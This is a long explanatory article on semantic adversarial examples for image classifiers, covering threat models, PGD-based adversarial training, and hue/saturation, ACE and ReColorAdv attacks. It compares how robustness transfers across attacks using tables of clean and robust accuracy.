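# Adversarial training on colour, texture and generator-edited images, and how far its robustness transfers to other attacks

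## Semantic adversarial examples and adversarial training

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as cat, ship or truck. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered so that the classifier gets it wrong. Most research concerns alterations too small for a person to notice. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the classifier during training and teach it the correct labels for the altered pictures. Since about 2018, a smaller body of work has applied this defence to pictures whose colour, texture or other attributes change visibly while the object stays recognisable.

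### Threat models and the Lp ball

A claim that a defence is robust means little unless it specifies what the attacker may do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call this specification a threat model and build it from assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal is usually to make the model give any wrong answer. Most studies assume a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the complete model with all its parameters and can compute how its error responds to a change in any pixel. A black-box attacker lacks this access and can at most send the model images and read its answers, so the white-box test is harsher. The studies differ most in the capabilities they assume, and "threat model" below mainly means the set of changes the attacker may make, with their limits.

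For a computer, a colour picture is a list of numbers, three per pixel (red, green and blue), each from 0 to 255 or, rescaled, from 0 to 1. An Lp perturbation $\delta$ adds a separate amount to every number in the list. Its size is the Lp norm

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

When $p=2$, the Lp norm of a perturbation is its ordinary length. As $p$ goes to infinity, it becomes the L∞ norm, which is the size of the largest single change. The Lp ball of radius $\varepsilon$ is the set of all perturbations whose norm is at most $\varepsilon$.

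CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet recur in these studies. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 10,000 pictures set aside for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of pictures but a hundred classes. The version of ImageNet that most studies use has about 1.3 million training photographs in a thousand classes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defences, set the L∞ limit at 8/255 for both CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet, and the L2 limit at 0.5 for the CIFAR datasets.

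These limits have to be small because each pixel can change independently of its neighbours, so a large budget would let noise hide the picture. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may shift every pixel by more than half the range of pixel values can turn any picture into a uniform grey. Neither a classifier nor a person could then tell what the picture had shown.

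### When the picture may change a lot

A person who sees a blue frog still sees a frog. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, took this as their starting point and dropped the demand that the change be small. Writing $F$ for the classifier and $\Omega$ for human vision, they asked for a picture $x^*$ with

$$\Omega(x^*) = \Omega(x) \quad\text{and}\quad F(x^*) \neq F(x).$$

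The classifier's answer changes while the person's stays the same. Nobody can compute $\Omega$, so every practical attack instead uses a family of changes that its designers believe will not alter a person's answer, within limits they choose by judgement. *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) sorts the usual families into spatial changes, which move parts of the picture; colour changes; and edits to the latent code from which a generative model draws the picture.

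Colour attacks must change colour without changing shape. RGB values mix the two, but HSV coordinates roughly separate them. Hue is the position on a colour wheel that runs from red through yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta back to red. Saturation is colourfulness, with grey at zero. Value is the largest of the three RGB numbers. Hosseini and Poovendran shift hue and saturation uniformly across all pixels and leave value unchanged, which preserves the object's outlines.

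Rotating the hue of a saturated red pixel, (255, 0, 0), by a third of the colour circle turns it saturated green, (0, 255, 0). The red and green channels each change by 255, their full range.

| Channel | Before | After | Change | Usual L∞ limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 255 | 0 | −255 | 8 |
| Green | 0 | 255 | +255 | 8 |
| Blue | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Turning a pure red pixel pure green changes two channels by 255 each, about 32 times the limit of 8. On the 0-to-1 scale, the pixel's L2 change is $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, nearly three times the RobustBench limit for a whole CIFAR picture. Near pure red, each degree of hue adds 4.25 to the green channel, so a limit of 8 permits a turn of less than two degrees. Any picture with some strong colour in it therefore leaves the Lp ball after a very small hue shift. Duller colours change less. The same 120-degree turn takes a greyish red of (140,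 120, 120) to (120, 140, 120), a change of 20 in two channels, and leaves a neutral grey unchanged.

HSV's value component doesn't match perceived lightness, which matters when setting limits on colour changes. Pure red and pure green have the same value, yet green looks much lighter. CIELUV corrects for this by describing each colour with a lightness L and two other numbers, U and V, so that the distance between two points roughly matches how different the colours look. On its lightness scale, from 0 to 100, a standard screen's pure red is near 53 and its pure green near 88. In *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) use CIELUV for ReColorAdv, an attack that applies one smooth, bounded colour mapping to every pixel. They also avoid HSV because the conversion from RGB is hard to differentiate, and most strong attacks rely on derivatives.

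Laidlaw and Feizi also explain why a large change of this kind can pass unnoticed when a much smaller amount of noise would not. If one function recolours the whole picture, pixels that matched before still match, and edges and shading stay in place. An Lp attacker on CIFAR-10 can change 3,072 values, each only slightly, whereas an attacker who shifts the hue changes a single value and can change it a lot. Neither attack's set of possible images contains the other's, so a defence against one does not guarantee robustness to the other.

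### One step of adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for model parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss $L$ small, the loss being a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Mądry and colleagues replaced each picture's loss with the worst loss an attacker could cause:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is a picture, $y$ its correct label and $S$ the set of allowed changes. The inner maximisation attacks the current model, and the outer minimisation trains the model on the pictures the attack produces. If the worst loss were close to zero for every picture, no change in $S$ could fool the model.

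Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite the name, the attacker climbs. Each iteration computes the direction in which the loss rises, takes a step of size $\alpha$ that way, and projects the result back into the allowed set if it has strayed outside:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_S\big(\delta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)\big).$$

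In the CIFAR-10 recipe of Mądry and colleagues, each training step begins by adding random noise of at most 8, on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, to every pixel channel in a batch of pictures. Then, seven times, the program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every channel, moves each channel by 2 in the direction that raises the loss, and limits its total change to 8. It trains on the altered pictures with their original labels, updating the parameters once. Because the update changes the model slightly, the attack starts from scratch on the next batch. Each iteration of PGD needs a forward and a backward pass, so a training step takes roughly eight times as much computation as an ordinary one.

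Training on the attacked picture might not lower the worst-case loss, because the worst picture changes as the parameters change. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the exact worst case gives a valid descent direction for the worst-case loss. Neural networks are not smooth in the required sense, and PGD finds only an approximate worst case, so the justification in practice is empirical. Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training, and when they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around a picture, the final losses clustered tightly.

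To train on a semantic attack, one replaces $x+\delta$ with a transformation $A(x;\delta)$ and lets $\delta$ stand for the settings of that transformation:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, A(x;\delta),\, y)\Big].$$

The rest of the procedure can stay the same. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, run PGD on a hue angle. The gradient passes back through the classifier and the colour conversion, and shows whether a larger or smaller angle would raise the loss. The program then moves the angle one step and clips it to a permitted interval. They use seven steps in training, as Mądry and colleagues did for noise. In face recognition, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *StyleAT*, apply the same loop to the code from which a generator produces a face. They project $\delta$ back into an L2 ball in the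 space of codes, where a short step can alter age or expression. The attacker's objective differs slightly. A face recogniser compares two pictures, so the attack lowers the similarity between the edited face and another photograph of the same person.

Xie and colleagues compare Lp and colour adversarial training in their theory. Both minimise an expected worst-case loss, and they differ only in which perturbations $\delta$ they allow. Lp training allows any $\delta$ within the limit, while colour training also requires $\delta$ to point in a direction that a slight colour change could produce. This description of colour training holds only for small changes, because a large change in hue does not follow a straight line in pixel space.

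A semantic attack used in adversarial training must be fast, because it runs afresh on every batch. Shapira and colleagues therefore train on a deliberately weakened version of their attack. The attack must also leave the image's label correct. A little noise will not turn a lemon into something else, but a change of hue might make it look like a lime, and training would then teach the model a wrong answer.

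### Clean, robust and union accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers a model's clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly. The wide network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change. Croce and colleagues note that computing this exactly for Lp balls is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so evaluators run an attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly. Some of these images may have adversarial versions that the attack missed. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack overstates it. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) warns of a false sense of security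 for this reason.

For the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, the bound fell as the attack got stronger. With the same model and the same limit of 8, accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against PGD with the seven steps used in training, and 45.8% with twenty steps. Some models appear far more robust than they are because training has made their gradients uninformative without removing the adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise against testing only with the attack used in training.

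This caution matters even more for semantic attacks, which have no agreed test suite like the one behind RobustBench. Xie and colleagues, for example, train with ten-step attacks. For testing, they raise the Lp attacks to a hundred steps but leave the colour attacks at their training settings, so their colour figures probably overstate robustness more than their Lp figures do. Attacks that change only a single hue angle are an exception, because a tester can try all 360 whole degrees and come close to the exact answer.

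Robustness to several attacks can be measured by average robust accuracy or by union accuracy, which is the share of pictures on which a model withstands every attack. If a model withstands noise on 60 of 100 pictures and a hue shift on 60, its average robust accuracy is 60%, but its union accuracy could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Union accuracy measures robustness to an attacker who picks the most damaging attack for each picture, and Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, consider it the more natural measure for security. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reported an early CIFAR-10 result of 47.0% union accuracy against three Lp attacks. *RAMP* (2024) also uses union accuracy as its main measure, whereas Xie and colleagues rely chiefly on the average, so headline figures from different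 papers are often not comparable. Union accuracy assumes that the attacker uses only one attack per picture, but Tramèr and Boneh prove that, for certain linear classifiers, combining weaker noise with a smaller rotation is more effective than using either one alone at full strength.

### Transfer, cost and the abandoned cue

The min-max objective covers only the changes in $S$. Within that set, robustness carries over from one search method to another. The model of Mądry and colleagues scored 46.8% against an attack with a different loss function, close to its 45.8% against PGD. It is harder to know whether robustness also transfers to changes outside $S$. A model trained on hue shifts might resist ReColorAdv, which also changes colour, and still fail against texture transfer or Lp noise. Finding out requires a held-out attack, meaning one not used in training. There is no reason to assume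 that robustness will transfer, since Tramèr and Boneh prove that, for a simple artificial task, there is a trade-off between robustness to L∞ noise and robustness to rotations and shifts.

Adversarial training also reduces clean accuracy. How much loss is acceptable depends on how likely an attack is and how much harm an error does. Carlini and colleagues observe that any loss may be too much where attacks are rare and errors do little harm.

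How a model became robust also matters. Imagine a classifier that takes only the value channel of HSV as its input. Shifts of hue or saturation would not change that input, so the classifier would score perfectly on the robustness test without having learned which colours an object can have. It would have lost a cue, a property of the picture that helps to decide the class, so it would be less accurate on clean pictures wherever colour was informative. It would also gain no protection against changes of texture or shape. Hosseini and Poovendran raised a similar doubt about their own colour-trained network in 2018. They cautioned that its robustness to colour shifts might not mean that it had learned higher-level features, and they expected other semantic attacks to fool it.

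## Training on hue, saturation and colour-filter attacks

Hosseini and Poovendran's doubts concerned a colour-trained network that had faced an attack with only two adjustable numbers. One number shifts every hue in the picture by the same angle on the colour wheel, and the other raises or lowers the saturation of every colour. ACE, a 2020 attack, adjusts the picture's tone curves, as a photographer might in Photoshop, using up to 192 numbers. Both attacks recolour the whole picture, but a computer can try nearly every setting of two numbers and only a tiny fraction of the settings of 192. This difference affects how to train against these attacks and how far to trust the results.

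### One hue shift and one saturation shift

Let $x_H$, $x_S$ and $x_V$ be a pixel's hue, saturation and value, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack chooses a hue shift $\delta_H$ and a saturation shift $\delta_S$ and changes every pixel in the same way:

$$x_H^* = (x_H+\delta_H) \bmod 1, \qquad x_S^* = \mathrm{clip}(x_S+\delta_S,\,0,\,1), \qquad x_V^* = x_V.$$

Hue wraps around the colour wheel, while saturation is limited to the range from grey to full colour. Separate random shifts for each pixel would also leave value unchanged, but would cover the picture in visible noise.

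The search for a harmful pair of shifts uses no gradients. It runs for up to 1,000 trials and stops at the first picture the classifier gets wrong. Each trial draws the hue shift from the whole wheel. Because a large saturation shift makes a picture look grey or garish, the range for saturation starts at zero and widens steadily to between −1 and 1 by the last trial. If all 1,000 trials run, about a third of them move saturation by less than 0.1 and about 15% move it by more than 0.5.

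Hosseini and Poovendran ran the attack on three CIFAR-10 classifiers. Two were VGG16 networks, a standard convolutional design, and the third was the L∞-trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under colour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ordinary training | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| L∞-trained network | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| VGG16, trained on random colour shifts | 89.9% | 69.1% |

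A single random hue shift fooled the ordinary VGG16 on just over 14% of pictures. After up to 1,000 trials per picture, the network still classified only 5.7% correctly. An attacker could often choose the wrong class too, because a correctly classified picture could be moved into more than three of the nine other classes on average.

L∞ training was almost no help, and a newer comparison makes it look worse. *The Shape of Events* (2026) rotated the hue of test pictures in steps of 36 degrees and found that, of nine models, the one with L∞ adversarial training lost the most accuracy. The paper suggests that such training makes a model rely less on fine texture and therefore more on colour. That would explain the drop, but a hue test alone can't confirm it.

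The third network in the table trained on both the original pictures and randomly colour-shifted copies in every epoch (pass through the training set), with hue shifts from the whole wheel and saturation shifts from −1 to 1. Training did not use attacks on the current model, so this was data augmentation rather than adversarial training in the min-max sense. It still raised robust accuracy by 63 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.7 points. The test, however, did search for harmful shifts, and it found one for roughly 23% of the pictures that the network classified correctly when unaltered.

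The pair base their doubt about what the network had learned on a general point about data augmentation, which they credit to earlier work by Jo and Bengio. They did not test the network on any other semantic attack, so their experiment does not show whether its robustness transfers.

Some of the shifted pictures may also be unfair tests. Chen, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Explore the Transformation Space for Adversarial Images*, object that many of them change colour too much to keep their meaning, and give a green bird as an example. The objection seems weak for CIFAR-10, where "bird" is one of ten broad classes and a green bird is plainly a bird. It would be stronger for a dataset that separates species. The attack is still used as a reference point. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework in which people judge adversarial pictures, includes it among its colour attacks and screens participants for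 colour blindness.

### ACE and the tone curve

ACE stands for Adversarial Color Enhancement. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against Image Color Transformation within Parametric Filter Space*, built it on a filter from research on automatic photo editing. The filter treats the red, green and blue channels separately. In each channel it maps old values to new ones along a curve made of $K$ straight pieces of equal width, and a parameter $\theta_k$ sets how steeply the $k$-th piece climbs. A channel value $x$ that falls in the $k$-th piece becomes

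$$F_\theta(x) = \frac{1}{\theta_{\mathrm{sum}}}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\theta_i + \big(Kx-(k-1)\big)\,\theta_k\right], \qquad \theta_{\mathrm{sum}}=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\theta_i.$$

The sum inside the brackets is the curve's rise over the earlier pieces, and the last term is its rise so far within the current piece. When all the parameters are equal, the picture doesn't change. If there are four pieces and the first parameter is twice each of the others, the first piece makes up two fifths of the total rise instead of a quarter. A value of 0.25 then becomes 0.4, and 0.5 becomes 0.6. Applying this curve only to the red channel makes the darker parts of the picture redder.

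Because the curve always rises from 0 to 1, it preserves the order from dark to bright within each channel. But it changes brightness, so ACE could fool even a classifier that used only HSV value.

Zhao and colleagues limit the filter's parameters rather than the pixel changes. Every $\theta_k$ starts at $1/K$ and must stay between $1/K$ and $\varepsilon/K$. Only the ratios between parameters matter, so $\varepsilon$ is the largest factor by which one piece may be steeper than another. With 64 pieces and $\varepsilon=8$, the formula allows a channel value to change by up to about 122 of the 255 levels, about fifteen times the usual L∞ limit on CIFAR-10.

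The attack uses projected gradient descent on these parameters to shrink the classifier's margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score.

### Training on ACE

Zhao and colleagues adversarially trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, using attacks with 64 pieces, $\varepsilon=8$ and 50 iterations, compared with seven iterations in the standard L∞ recipe. They trained for 30 epochs, kept the checkpoint with the best clean accuracy on 500 of the test images, and evaluated it on the other 9,500.

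A revised version of the paper, *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space* (2020, revised 2023), renames the attack AdvCF and adds tests on two held-out colour attacks, ReColorAdv and ColorFool. ColorFool tries random colour shifts but limits them in regions such as skin and sky, where people notice odd colours. The L∞ attack in the comparison is I-FGSM, which takes repeated gradient steps like PGD.

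| Test pictures | Ordinary training | ACE training | L∞ training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.6% | 87.2% | 86.7% |
| ACE | 7.1% | 54.0% | 16.5% |
| ColorFool | 7.4% | 42.4% | 0.7% |
| ReColorAdv | 0.2% | 8.5% | 20.1% |
| L∞ noise | 7.8% | 5.5% | 49.6% |

Training on ACE raised robust accuracy against ACE from 7.1% to 54.0% when the attack used the same settings as in training. It lowered clean accuracy by 8.4 points, nearly as much as L∞ training did. When Zhao and colleagues gave the attack a larger $\varepsilon$ or more pieces, robust accuracy fell but always stayed far above the undefended network's 7.1%.

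Training on ACE raised robust accuracy against ColorFool by 35 points, about three quarters of the gain against ACE itself. It raised accuracy against ReColorAdv by only 8 points, less than L∞ training did. Zhao and colleagues explain the difference by noting that ACE and ColorFool recolour a picture fairly evenly, while ReColorAdv's changes are more local and so closer to pixel noise. They also suspect that ReColorAdv works more through brightness, since it survives conversion to greyscale better than the other colour attacks do. Both explanations fit the table, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

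ACE training gave no protection against L∞ noise. The ACE-trained network scored 5.5%, two points below the undefended network, but with only one network of each kind, that gap may be chance. The L∞-trained network's score of 0.7% against ColorFool is harder to dismiss, because ColorFool uses no gradients, so uninformative gradients can't have distorted the result.

The paper's first version also shows feature maps from the first layer, which look smoother after ACE training. Zhao and colleagues interpret these maps as closer to the picture's meaning. A few examples are weak evidence for that, and the smoothness may only reflect the uniform recolouring in the training data.

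### Random draws and worst-case search

Random augmentation lowers a model's average loss over all colour shifts, whereas adversarial training lowers the largest loss. Suppose a classifier mislabels a certain picture under 5% of the possible shifts. With one random draw per epoch, the model will train on one of those shifts only about once in twenty epochs. An attacker who tries 1,000 random shifts is almost certain to find one that causes an error.

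A compromise, worst-of-$k$ training, draws $k$ random shifts for each picture and trains on the one the model handles worst. In the example above, ten draws would include a bad shift about 40% of the time. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) notes that the method moves from a random choice towards an exhaustive grid search as $k$ grows. It needs no gradient with respect to the shift, so it is easy to apply to almost any colour change.

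A hue and saturation attack has only two parameters, so a tester can search a fine grid of their values, which is not feasible for noise on 3,072 separate values. Combining every whole degree of hue with 21 levels of saturation makes 7,560 versions of a picture, each needing one forward pass. That is too slow for training but feasible for a test. The grid search is also a direct check for gradient masking, in which uninformative gradients make a model look robust. If it finds many errors that a gradient attack missed, the gradient attack was too weak to measure robustness.

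The best evidence that this matters comes from rotations and small translations, an attack with three parameters. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, found that gradient methods do not reliably find the worst case. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirmed that grid search finds the most adversarial examples. A finer grid of 7,500 transformations lowered accuracy only slightly further, so the coarser grid had already found most of the errors. Gradient attacks on hue could well miss the worst case too, because the loss may have several peaks around the colour wheel, and an attack that starts near a low one will stop there.

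Engstrom and colleagues also found that random augmentation gives only modest robustness to rotation and translation. The 69.1% reached by the VGG16 trained on colour-shifted images looks much better, perhaps because networks learn to ignore hue more easily than position.

Random sampling works poorly once an attack has many parameters. Zhao and colleagues compared ACE with random draws from the same set of curves on 1,000 ImageNet-style images. The random version was much weaker, even with ten times as many trials. Adding more pieces to the curves strengthened the gradient attack but made random search even less successful.

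Training on random ACE curves would expose a network to mostly mild changes. If the 64 slopes of a curve are independent random numbers, the steep and flat pieces largely cancel out. At $\varepsilon=8$, a typical random curve moves a mid-grey value by only about 7 levels, although the limit allows a shift of about 99. A random hue shift is as likely to be large as small, so the good result from random hue shifts is weak evidence of how well training on random ACE curves would work.

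Chen and colleagues compared random and optimised recolouring in training. Their attack multiplies each pixel's red, green and blue values by a 3-by-3 matrix and adds a constant to each, so twelve numbers define the recolouring of a whole picture. It can also divide the picture into groups of similar colours and use a separate set of twelve numbers for each group. They retrained a small CIFAR-10 network from scratch with three kinds of training data and tested it on pictures that combined colour changes with slight shifts and distortions of position. The harder test set contains pictures that the original network misclassified by a wide margin.

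| Added training pictures | Clean accuracy | Easier test set | Harder test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 68.6% | 29.4% |
| Random colour changes | 78.7% | 68.7% | 30.6% |
| Optimised changes | 75.6% | 79.7% | 50.9% |

Random changes added about one point at most, and optimised changes added 11 and 21 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that random augmentation contributes little. However, their set-up exaggerates the difference, because the optimised attack could raise or lower each of the twelve numbers by up to 0.25, while the random changes could only raise them. If the attack used a single matrix for the whole picture, the random draws covered one part in 4,096 of the space the attack could search.

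The test was also easier than a real attack, because all the test pictures were made to fool the original network, not the retrained ones. This is why plain retraining with no added pictures already withstood 68.6% of them. The optimised training pictures also came from an attack on the original network, so the model never trained against attacks on its current state. The experiment suggests that optimised recolouring works better than random recolouring for training, but it can't be used to measure how much better.

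Results were more mixed on SVHN, a dataset of digits photographed from houses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) trained classifiers on it using a learned model that varies an image's hue and background colour. Training on random variations did worse than the baseline methods. MRT, which searches for the most difficult variations, did marginally better than the baselines, but a related method, MAT, did worse. SVHN already contains digits in many colours, so these methods had little room to improve on the baselines.

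### Recolouring in studies since 2025

No image-classification study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the ACE experiment by training on a single optimised hue, saturation or filter attack and testing on others. Recent work on classifiers tends either to combine colour with other attacks, as Xie and colleagues do with Lp noise, or to measure colour robustness without training for it.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, used the second approach on 36 large vision models. They gave each ImageNet test picture one random hue shift from anywhere on the colour wheel. In the six models with detailed results, this made between 7.7% and 16.1% of previously correct answers wrong. One random change in saturation made only 1.1% to 4.1% wrong, even though it could turn a picture nearly grey.

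Such figures measure robustness to random colour changes, not to an attacker who searches for a change that fools the model. The ordinary VGG16 also failed on only about 14% of pictures after one random hue shift, but on more than 94% after a search over hue and saturation. The newer models may hold up far better under a search, but testing one random change per picture can't show whether they do.

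The closest recent counterpart to training on a colour attack comes from robotics. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) tested the effect of shining a coloured spotlight on the workspace of a robot arm controlled by SmolVLA, a model that turns camera pictures and a written instruction into movements. The spotlight had six settings, including hue, saturation and height, and an optimiser tried 300 combinations to find the most harmful one. In one set of simulated tasks, the robot's success rate fell from 81.2% to 15.4% under random spotlights and to zero under the optimised one.

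Watanabe and colleagues then trained the model on camera pictures with random changes to hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. Its success rate was 79.4% in normal light, 77.4% under random spotlights and 78.8% under the optimised spotlight. In two other sets of tasks, the optimised light did little or no more harm than random light. Training with random changes had closed the gap between random and optimised light, though partly by teaching the model to ignore colour.

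Their own defence, which varies every property except hue, starts from the min-max objective of adversarial training but replaces the inner maximisation with uniform random draws, because an exact search would take too much computation. Their results suggest that random draws can be enough when the attack has few settings. But their optimised spotlight kept the same settings in every episode, whereas an attacker who recolours pictures for a classifier can choose a new shift for each picture.

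## Training on ReColorAdv and how far its robustness transfers

In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, L∞ training protected a network from ReColorAdv better than training on ACE did. When Laidlaw and Feizi introduced ReColorAdv in 2019, they had already found that L∞ training protected their network from it, but that ReColorAdv training gave almost no protection from L∞ noise.

### A colour mapping on a grid

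ReColorAdv builds one function $f$ that takes a colour and returns a colour, and applies it to every pixel. A hue shift is a function of this kind with a single adjustable number. ReColorAdv allows almost any function that changes colours slightly and gradually.

The attack first converts each pixel to CIELUV and rescales the three coordinates to run from 0 to 1:

$$c = \left(\frac{L}{100},\; \frac{U+100}{200},\; \frac{V+100}{200}\right).$$

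It then lays a grid of 16 by 32 by 32 points through this cube of colours. Each grid point $g_j$ has an adjustable colour $\theta_j$, which is what $f$ returns for it. Most pixel colours fall between grid points, inside a small box with eight corners, and there the attack uses trilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the corners' values:

$$f(c) = \sum_{j=1}^{8} w_j(c)\,\theta_j.$$

The weight $w_j$ is the product of three numbers, one per axis, and each number is larger the closer $c$ is to that corner along its axis. If a colour lies a quarter of the way across the box on all three axes, the nearest corner gets a weight of $0.75^3$, about 0.42, and the farthest gets $0.25^3$, about 0.02. The eight weights add up to 1.

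No grid colour may move by more than 0.06 along any coordinate. The same limit holds for the colours in between, because interpolation averages the shifts of the surrounding grid colours. On the lightness scale, 0.06 is 6 units out of 100. Laidlaw and Feizi give the limit for U and V as 3 units, explaining that people notice changes in chroma more easily than in lightness, but by their rescaling formula, 0.06 equals 12 units.

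The discrepancy makes little difference to how the attack compares in size with others. For a mid-grey pixel of (128, 128, 128), a change that uses every limit in full moves one RGB channel by about 30 levels if the limit for U and V is 12 units, and by about 20 if it is 3. Both figures are well above the usual L∞ limit of 8 and far below the 122 levels that ACE can reach or the 255 of a large hue rotation.

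These limits alone would let the attack turn a light grey greenish and a slightly darker grey purplish. A smoothness penalty discourages this by comparing the shift at each grid point with the shifts at its neighbours $N(j)$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}}(f)=\sum_j\sum_{k\in N(j)}\big\|(\theta_j-g_j)-(\theta_k-g_k)\big\|_2.$$

The penalty is zero when every colour shifts by the same amount. Laidlaw and Feizi also kept the grid coarser for lightness than for U and V. With a finer lightness grid, the attack sometimes coloured the light parts of a white car green and its dark parts purple.

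The attack minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + 0.05\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}}$, where the first term is the margin by which the correct class's score exceeds the highest wrong-class score, or zero if a wrong class scores higher. It runs projected gradient descent on the grid colours, clipping them to their limits, and keeps the result from the step with the lowest loss. The attack also works in RGB, with a limit of about 25 levels per channel, but that version can leave bright green patches and was slightly weaker. An undefended network kept 5.9% accuracy under the RGB version, compared with 3.0% under the CIELUV version.

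The grid has 16,384 points and so 49,152 adjustable numbers, sixteen times as many as the values in a CIFAR-10 picture. Most of them don't affect a given picture, because its colours don't lie near them, and the penalty keeps the rest from varying independently. But testers still can't try every setting, the way they can with a single hue angle, so the measured robustness depends on how long the gradient search runs. The network that Laidlaw and Feizi trained on ReColorAdv scored 50.2% against a 100-step attack and 45.8% against a 300-step one.

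### The cross-attack table

Laidlaw and Feizi took a ResNet-32, a small convolutional network, already trained on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, and trained it for another 50 epochs on batches of 500 images, half unaltered and half attacked. The attacks ran for 300 steps in testing and 100 in training, compared with seven in the L∞ training recipe of Mądry and colleagues.

They trained separate networks on ReColorAdv, on L∞ noise with a limit of 8, on StAdv, which moves pixels along a smooth flow field, and on combinations of these. A combined attack applies its changes to the same picture one after another and optimises all their settings together. These are the results for CIELUV ReColorAdv:

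| Training attack | Unaltered | ReColorAdv | L∞ noise | StAdv | ReColorAdv plus L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| ReColorAdv | 88.7% | 45.8% | 5.7% | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| L∞ noise | 84.8% | 50.6% | 30.6% | 16.0% | 8.9% |
| StAdv | 82.7% | 8.0% | 0.5% | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| ReColorAdv plus L∞ | 88.5% | 19.5% | 7.5% | 2.7% | 5.2% |

ReColorAdv training raised accuracy against ReColorAdv by about 43 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 points. Its robustness carried over to the RGB version of the attack, where the network scored 43.5%, but the network scored only 5.7% against L∞ noise. The L∞-trained network scored 30.6% against noise and 50.6% against ReColorAdv. It beat the colour-trained network on the colour attack but lost about twice as much clean accuracy. Robustness hardly transferred between recolouring and StAdv in either direction.

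A network trained with TRADES did better still, scoring 59.2% against ReColorAdv and 53.6% against L∞ noise. TRADES is a form of L∞ training that also penalises a model when its predictions differ between clean and attacked images. However, this network was a WideResNet, which is much larger than the ResNet-32, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the training method from that of the architecture.

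Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) made a fairer comparison in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. They trained ResNet-50 networks with TRADES and with ordinary L∞ adversarial training, then tested them against the ReColorAdv and L∞ attacks at the 2019 limits. TRADES did better by 6 points against ReColorAdv and by 3.5 against L∞ noise. The gap against L∞ noise had been 23 points in 2019, so most of that earlier gap probably came from the larger network and differences in training.

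### Why joint training failed in 2019

The network trained on ReColorAdv plus L∞ noise scored 19.5% against ReColorAdv alone and 7.5% against noise alone, in each case less than half the score of the network trained on just that attack. Against the combined attack it was trained on, it scored 5.2%, below the 8.9% of the network trained only on noise.

The longer tests suggest that the training attack was too weak, not that the two kinds of robustness conflict. Against L∞ noise, the jointly trained network scored 21.4% when the attack took 100 steps, as in training, and 7.5% when it took 300. The L∞-trained network's score fell only from 32.2% to 30.6%. The joint network seems to have learned to resist attacks that stop too early. Laidlaw and Feizi suggest that combined attacks need more steps because they have more settings to optimise, which means that training on them properly takes a lot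 of computation.

Joint training helped for at least one pair of attacks. When the same procedure was used with StAdv and L∞ noise, the network scored 35.4% against noise, higher than the network trained on noise alone, and 42.7% against ReColorAdv.

In 2020, Laidlaw and colleagues tried a different kind of joint training. They attacked each picture separately with L∞ noise, L2 noise, StAdv and ReColorAdv, then trained on either the average or the largest of the four losses. They measured L∞ robustness with AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks.

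| Training attack | Unaltered | ReColorAdv | L∞ noise | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ReColorAdv | 93.4% | 65.0% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| L∞ noise | 86.8% | 54.5% | 49.0% | 4.8% |
| All four, average loss | 86.8% | 64.8% | 39.9% | 20.3% |
| All four, largest loss | 84.0% | 63.8% | 25.7% | 40.0% |

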